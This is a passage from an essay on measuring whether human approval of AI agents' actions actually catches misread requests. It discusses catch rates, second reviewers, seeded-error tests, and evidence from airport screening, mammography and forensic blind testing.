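Critics of human oversight also worry about that kind of transfer inside organisations. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who has little real control over a technology but can take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it.

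Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, made a related complaint at a technology conference shortly after Yue's accident. She used the phrase "accountability laundering" for companies that excuse themselves by saying that the algorithm did it (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). A compulsory approver would let them also say that an employee approved it. If the colleague on the communications desk approves a notice for the wrong Tuesday, the record will show the colleague's name, even though they could not have known from the screen which Tuesday the manager meant.

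The reply is that a properly enforced oversight duty would protect the approver. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a system that people can oversee "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that regulators should read this as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both the provider and the organisation that uses the system accountable. On that reading, a company that gave an approver a one-line command and ten seconds to judge it would itself have broken the law. Abolishing the duty would not protect the approver, because the company could keep the same approval step without having to make it workable.

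This reply is convincing about what the law could achieve, but it requires someone to prove that a check was ineffective. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that this is difficult, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased person would have decided. It is easier to show that a check missed a misread request, since the person who made the request can usually say what they meant. Crawford's own proposal, a full record of what each agent did and who was responsible for it, would also help. In the Citibank case, the court could establish which fields the staff had filled in, what the warning said and what each approver believed.

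The utility can avoid much of the problem by splitting the approval between several people. The manager could confirm the date and the condition about the repair, and an engineer with the network map could confirm the streets. The colleague on the communications desk would then be responsible only for the wording, which they can judge from the screen.

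## How can an organisation measure whether its check works?

Suppose the utility splits its approvals in this way, and a year later a director asks whether the check works. The utility can't calculate the catch rate from the software's logs, which will show how many actions people approved and how long they took over each one. Staff confidence ratings and counts of customer complaints, which the utility may also have collected, don't give the catch rate either.

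Two reviewers with the same approval rate can catch very different shares of misreadings. If agents misread 300 of 10,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would reject those 300 and approve the other 97%. A reviewer who rejected 300 requests at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about nine misreadings. An extreme approval rate can still be a warning sign, because someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing its work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends comparing a machine's measured error rate with how often people override it.

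In the experiment with programmers, neither time nor confidence reliably showed whether people had caught a defect. A fall in complaints could mean either that the agent has improved or that people have stopped noticing its errors.

### From doubt to a changed decision

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people handle false answers from systems such as customer service chatbots. It separates scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

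The same steps apply to the power-cut notice, and each one leaves different evidence and calls for a different remedy:

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Possible remedy if people fail here |
|---|---|---|
| The manager doubts the recipient list | A question or a flag | Point out where the agent tends to go wrong |
| The manager checks it | The manager opens the map | Put the map on the main screen |
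| The manager finds the error | The manager names the wrong streets | Ask an engineer to check the streets |
| The manager changes course | A corrected list or a cancelled notice | Make the list easier to correct |

An approval log records only the final decision, and most research has a similar gap. Blanchard and colleagues classified all 18 studies in their main table as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. When a study measures only reliance and a warning doesn't change people's decisions, the results often can't show whether people ignored the warning or took it seriously but failed to find the error.

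General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to whether medical students took the model's diagnostic advice. In a study by Spearing and colleagues, people became more sceptical of AI as a source, but individual false claims still influenced them as much as before. A utility that surveyed its staff after similar training might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

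Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Such a measure might raise both the catch rate and the number of false rejections. Cabrera and colleagues had more success with descriptions of where a system tends to fail, which helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

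The review also shows why an organisation should test people and models together. In a study by Bean and colleagues, language models tested alone identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These studies mostly concern false statements, but a model's score alone is no better a guide to how well people will spot its misreadings.

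### What a catch rate of 40% means

Suppose the agents misread 3% of 10,000 requests, and reviewers catch 40% of the misreadings and wrongly reject 5% of the correct interpretations. These figures are invented, but they show how the two rates combine:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Read correctly | 9,215 | 485 | 9,700 |
| Total | 9,395 | 605 | 10,000 |

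The check lets 180 misreadings through and stops 485 correct interpretations, so four out of five rejections are mistakes. Even without counting the reviewers' time, the check is worthwhile only if an average misreading does more than four times as much harm as an average false rejection (485 false rejections ÷ 120 misreadings caught). A misread request for a mass text message easily meets that condition, but a misread request for a list that only the manager will use may not.

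The same check is less worthwhile when agents misread fewer requests. If the agents misread only 1% of requests, reviewers with the same two rates catch 40 misreadings and stop 495 correct interpretations. The check is worthwhile only if a misreading does more than 12 times as much harm as a false rejection. An organisation therefore needs to repeat this calculation whenever it changes the model.

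### Does a second reviewer help?

Suppose a second person reviews everything the first one approves, and also catches 40% of the misreadings they see. They stop 72 of the remaining 180, so the two together catch 192 of the 300, or 64%:

> combined catch rate = 1 − (share the first reviewer misses × share of those the second also misses) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. If both look at a screen that doesn't show the date, they will both miss the wrong Tuesday. The result depends on how far their misses overlap:

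| Overlap | Misreadings caught | Misreadings left in effect |
|---|---|---|
| They miss the same errors | 120 (40%) | 180 |
| Their misses are unrelated | 192 (64%) | 108 |
| Neither catches any error that the other catches | 240 (80%) | 60 |

The bottom row supports splitting an approval between a manager who knows the date and an engineer who knows the streets. But a second reviewer also rejects some correct interpretations. If the two reviewers' false rejections are also unrelated, the number of correct interpretations they stop rises from 485 to about 946.

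In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, Cymek (2024) tested second reviewers in a laboratory. Sixty people searched for the letter E in blurred images made to resemble mammograms. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. People working alone found 39.8% of the letters. Pairs found 70.9% when the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. Their individual scores would have produced about 73% if their misses had been unrelated, so the two inspectors missed the same letters only slightly more often than expected by chance.

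In a second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks and spent less time searching. The pairs still found more letters than people working alone. But Cymek cites two aviation studies in which two people monitoring an autopilot caught no more failures than one.

Misses probably overlap more when people check an agent's work than they did in this experiment. Everyone knew what an E looked like, so they missed letters mainly by overlooking them. Approvers may instead share a mistaken belief, as Citibank's did, and so miss the same error. Records of double checks can't show how independent the reviewers were. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of checks in which two nurses verify a medicine, warns that a documented check may have been only a "primed" confirmation.

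### A seeded-error test, step by step

To measure the catch rate, somebody has to know which interpretations are wrong. An organisation can harmlessly place known errors, called *seeded errors*, among real work. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly lists "mystery shopping exercises", which use deliberately misleading information, as a way to ensure that human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

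The utility could run a test as follows:

1. **Choose the misreadings.** A small team writes 60, with ten each of wrong defaults, dropped conditions, wrong referents, wrong scopes, wrong values and forgotten constraints. Each group includes minor and severe examples.
2. **Alter the interpretation of a real request.** When the manager asks for a notice about tomorrow, the screen shows next Tuesday's date. An invented request wouldn't work, because the manager would know they hadn't written it. It could work for a colleague who approves other people's requests.
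3. **Block the action.** Nothing goes out, whichever button the manager presses. The screen then reveals the test and shows the agent's original interpretation for a normal check. The team leaves urgent requests alone.
4. **Record what the manager noticed.** Someone who rejects the notice because of its tone has not caught the wrong date. The team also asks what the manager meant, in case the agent had misread the date and the alteration happened to correct it.
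5. **Measure false rejections separately.** The team takes a sample of untouched requests and asks whoever wrote them whether the agent's interpretation was right. It then counts the false rejections among the correct interpretations.
6. **Repeat the test.** The team writes new errors each quarter, and after any change to the agent, the screen or the workload.

If reviewers catch 24 of the 60 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 40%, but luck could have moved it a long way. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval. Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96:

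> interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from about 29% to 53%. With 240 caught out of 600, it would narrow to between 36% and 44%. For a single kind of misreading, four caught out of ten gives an interval from 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use. If reviewers caught 30 of 60 in the next quarter, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

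The mix of errors in a test matters as much as their number. Suppose reviewers catch nine in ten wrong values but only one in ten forgotten constraints. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would catch 50% of the errors. If four fifths of the agents' real misreadings are forgotten constraints, reviewers would catch only 26% of the real misreadings. The utility can estimate the real mix by picking completed actions at random and asking the people who requested them what they had meant.

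An organisation can use the same seeded errors to test whether a second reviewer adds anything. If two people each catch 24 of the 60 and their misses are unrelated, about 22 errors should get past both. If 34 get past both, the pair has caught only 26 (43%), two more than either caught alone.

### What airports have learned

Many airports already run a test of this kind. Their software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of some passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). The target rate was one planted image in 2.9% of bags.

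They first asked how many images it takes to compare screeners fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison. For decisions that affect someone's job, researchers recommend at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first six months and would have taken 728 in the last six, more than any screener saw. By then average scores had risen so high that they barely distinguished one screener from another. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images.

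A utility with ten approvers would therefore need about 1,000 seeded errors to compare them even roughly. With 60, it can measure the check as a whole but cannot fairly rank the approvers.

Buser and colleagues also compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those who scored higher on planted images found more. But scores were higher on planted images than in covert tests, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. Seeded misreadings could overstate a catch rate in the same way if they are more obvious than an agent's real mistakes.

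The airport could not identify false alarms from its data because the system counted rejected bags, and many of those held too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. The utility would have the same problem if it counted every rejected notice as a suspected misreading.

### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms in that work showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work were found by all six.

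The setting changed along with the proportion of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. However, the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they thought patients were waiting for a result. In several experiments with AI systems, half the items were also wrong, so participants probably caught a larger share of the errors than they would at work.

For this reason, the utility should spread its seeded errors thinly. Sixty among 10,000 requests would raise the share of misreadings only from 3% to about 3.6%. This is harder with severe errors because they are rare. If an agent texts the wrong city once in 10,000 requests, even 20 seeded examples would make the error far more common, and reviewers might start looking for it. Even if reviewers caught all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

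### Secrecy and trust

People may also work more carefully when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this can inflate forensic laboratories' accuracy on declared tests. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, raise the same problem with seeded flaws. They want AI companies to report how many such flaws get past both automated monitors and human reviewers, and say that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

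Staff can agree to a test without knowing when it will happen. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study had given written consent, but none reported recognising a planted case during their normal work.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center hid its tests from analysts. Between 2015 and 2018, its quality team submitted 973 mock cases, with invented names and realistic evidence, through the police property room. Analysts completed 901 of them in that period and recognised 51 as tests. Their clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and a gun that "smelled familiar", although the examiner had never handled it.

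The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. Analysts have to explain how they recognised the test, which helps the quality team make the next one more realistic. The reward also made analysts very alert to the programme, which could affect how they work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

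One of the mock cases contained something close to a misread request. A police officer's form was for a drug analysis, with a box ticked for fingerprint work as well. The supervisor and the analyst were both supposed to look for the tick, and both missed it. The laboratory responded by having a third person look for it too, which will help only if that person doesn't miss it for the same reason. All 901 cases still counted as satisfactory, apparently because a drugs case passed if the analyst identified the right substance. The utility could make the same scoring mistake if it scored the notice's wording and ignored who received it.

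Staff are more likely to accept tests if the results are used to fix problems rather than punish people. If most reviewers miss a wrong recipient list, the utility should first check whether the screen is at fault. The tests themselves will probably also keep people alert, which is one reason airports use them, so a catch rate measured during a testing programme may not last after it ends.

### When the right answer changes

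A seeded-error test assumes that the person had a settled intention, but people sometimes decide what they want only after they see a result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list users' "subjective and changing correctness criteria" among the difficulties of checking agents. Suppose the manager wants the notice to go to everyone on the line, then sees 900 names and decides to text only the businesses. The log records a correction, but the agent had read the request correctly, so the manager hasn't caught a misreading. If the new list is better, the manager hasn't made a false rejection either.

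The utility could ask the manager to note the recipients, date and condition before the agent shows its interpretation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. The team could then compare the interpretation with what the manager meant at the time, and count changes of mind separately. But writing the details down may help the manager notice an error, so asking for notes on only a small sample of requests would give a more realistic catch rate.

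### A review queue without a study of its reviewers

An industrial system from October 2026 shows how easily an organisation can leave out this kind of measurement. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes software that reads a factory's maintenance records and works out which part failed, why, and what fixed it. The records are terse. One reads "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", meaning that somebody changed a bearing on an elevator in the parboiling area of a rice plant. The software turns each record into separate facts, each with a confidence score and the words that support it. Technicians then verify, correct or reject the facts, starting with the least certain. Engineers and AI agents can consult the results.

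Raj tested the software on 400 artificial work orders. When asked for the most likely cause of each of 28 recurring faults, it was right 82.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the causes typed into the original records. A program simulated the review, with no technician taking part. It verified only facts that came from structured columns, such as the one for root causes. Raj acknowledges that there is no study of how technicians engage with verification, and calls this "the main operational risk".

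Careless approval is a considerable risk because it makes an error look more certain. When the software ranks possible causes, it weights an unverified cause in proportion to its confidence score and counts a verified one fully. If a language model filled in a wrong cause with a confidence of 0.7, that cause would count as 1 after a technician approved it. Technicians can also approve every fact above a chosen confidence level at once. The log would show who did so and when, but not whether anyone had read the facts.

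A seeded-error test would suit this queue. The plant could take repairs whose cause its engineers had established by inspection, enter a wrong cause for some of them, and keep those entries out of the shared records. Some of the wrong causes should have high confidence scores, because technicians are most likely to approve those in bulk.
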